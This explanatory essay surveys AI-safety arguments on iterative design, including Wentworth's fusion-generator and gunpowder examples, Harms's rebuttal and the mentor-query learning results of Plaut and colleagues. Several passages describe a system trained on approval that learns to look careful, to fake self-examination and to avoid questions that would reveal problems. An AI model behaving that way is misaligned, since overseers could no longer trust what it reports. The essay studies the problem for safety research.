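Even a truthful system may not be enough if people don't know what to ask it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The design works, and soon everyone has the plans. But the generator can easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have confirmed this if asked, but nobody asked, so its answer left it out. Testing the generator wouldn't have revealed the danger either, because it works as intended.

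An obvious reply is that the system should raise the question itself. A design at Arbital's third level would do this by comparing the outcome the user expects (cheap power) with the outcome it predicts (cheap power and homemade bombs) and reporting the difference.

Wentworth answers with the example of a medieval lord who has never heard of gunpowder. The lord watches an enemy run water through a dung heap and mix the result with coal and brimstone. One AI warns that the powder will explode, while another says that the process is a ceremony that lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, and hearing them argue won't help much. He could find out by following the recipe, but he would then be mixing explosives on the instructions of an AI that may not be friendly. Consulting experts has a similar problem, because people outside a field find it hard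 to tell good experts from bad ones.

A warning therefore helps only if the lord has good reason to trust the AI that gives it. Wentworth accepts that a system known to be aligned could tell people what to look for, but they would first need a way to establish that it is aligned. Training on people's approval may make this harder. Wentworth compares it to a software executive rewarding developers for reducing error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some faults and make the others fail silently. Similarly, if people reward a system for seeming careful, it may learn to ask questions that reassure them and avoid those that would reveal a problem.

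Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, is more hopeful. Harms imagines a human-level system trained, imperfectly, to accept correction and closely watched by a large team. The system would look for flaws in its own thinking and report them. If it raised a difficult question, other systems could paraphrase its argument to remove persuasive wording before sceptical experts read it. This makes manipulation harder, which might help the lord a little, but the lord's experts don't know about gunpowder either.

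In the comments, Wentworth objects that training can reward a system for sounding as if it has searched its own mind, but can't directly reward it for actually searching, and faking the search may be easier. Harms compares the system to a student who passes algebra tests. The student could be cheating, but if they also pass harder tests with the teacher out of the room, they probably know algebra. Wentworth replies that people who measure one thing as a stand-in for another usually misunderstand how the two are related.

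The comparison with algebra is weakest for motives, because a system that knows about the tests can behave well in them for more than one reason. But Harms claims only that success is possible. Allowing a 25% chance of disaster from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about the goal, Harms arrives at

$$0.75 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 11\%.$$

These are guesses, and the calculation treats the three dangers as independent. Even so, both writers think the plan would probably fail, but they disagree about whether anyone can know this in advance.

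### Mistakes that allow no second attempt

Agile teams and managers who correct drafts both try something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argues that people will probably survive advanced AI if this loop works, so researchers should concentrate on cases where it doesn't. Leaded petrol, for example, made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people became clear only after decades of widespread use. If plans for a fusion generator also helped people build bombs, the first bomb would reveal the problem, but nobody could recall the plans. The loop could also fail if an AI's abilities grew so suddenly that its designers had to get everything right the first time.

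Herd relies on a slower transition, with months or years between near-human and superhuman AI, in which people can question the system and rebuild it if they don't like the answers. Herd concedes that the risks in a fast transition might be severe enough to rule the approach out. Harms thinks watchful developers could notice a sudden jump and shut the system down, but doesn't consider this guaranteed. Even in a slow transition, no one could retract the plans for the generator once they were online.

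A question can help here because it provides information without a trial. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces one situation after another and can ask a mentor what to do in any of them. Each action has some chance $\mu_t$ of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, so the chance of getting through $T$ decisions is the product

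$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

The agent never observes these chances and can learn only from the mentor. The aim is for the agent to be almost as safe as the mentor while asking about a shrinking share of decisions.

In the worst case, an agent that seldom asks questions cannot reliably avoid catastrophe. Suppose the agent approves refunds, and the safe decision depends on the amount. If the amounts fall into many narrow bands, and the right answer in one band gives no clue about the next, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess may carry only a small risk, but a 0.1% risk taken 5,000 times leads to catastrophe with a probability of 99.3%. Plaut and colleagues prove that when the mentor's decisions can follow any pattern, the worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 100% if the share of decisions an agent asks about falls to zero, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided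 catastrophe.

Questions can become rare if the mentor's decisions follow a rule simple enough to learn and the agent knows the type of rule. Suppose the mentor approves refunds up to a fixed amount. Once the agent has seen an approval at $400 and a refusal at $600, it needs help only with amounts in between. The set of possible rules must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if nobody can choose situations precisely enough to keep presenting the hardest cases. Both numbers measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers the rules can produce. The refund rule needs the second condition, because an opponent who chose every amount could keep picking ones from the gap. Under either condition, as the number of decisions grows, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks a question both go to zero.

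The agent that achieves this mostly follows rules that fit the mentor's past answers. It asks when a situation is too different from the relevant ones it has already asked about, and it also asks at random, which helps it learn even where it wouldn't have felt unsure. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the probability of a random question is

$$p = T^{-1/(4n+2)}.$$

Across a million refund decisions based only on the amount, the agent asks at random about 10% of the time. If each case takes ten numbers to describe, the rate rises to 72%. The questions become rarer over time, but for complicated work, getting them to a low rate could take far more decisions than anyone would want to supervise.

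Even the positive result requires what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization: what the mentor does in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar one. In symbols, if $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$,

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \leq L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for some constant $L$. Deleting a spare copy of the sales records and deleting the only copy may look almost the same to an agent, so its description of the situation has to capture the difference.

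An agent that never approves a refund might be perfectly safe, but it wouldn't be useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do their job well. In one example, an agent chooses between two actions, one leading to a high reward forever and the other to a low one. An agent that learns by trying can't tell which is which until it is too late, but an agent with a mentor can ask. The paper proves that, under similar conditions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and its questions again become rare.

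All of these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor. The medieval lord would be a poor mentor for an agent that handles gunpowder. Plaut and colleagues write in the 2024 paper that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists for a task, it may be better not to use AI for it.
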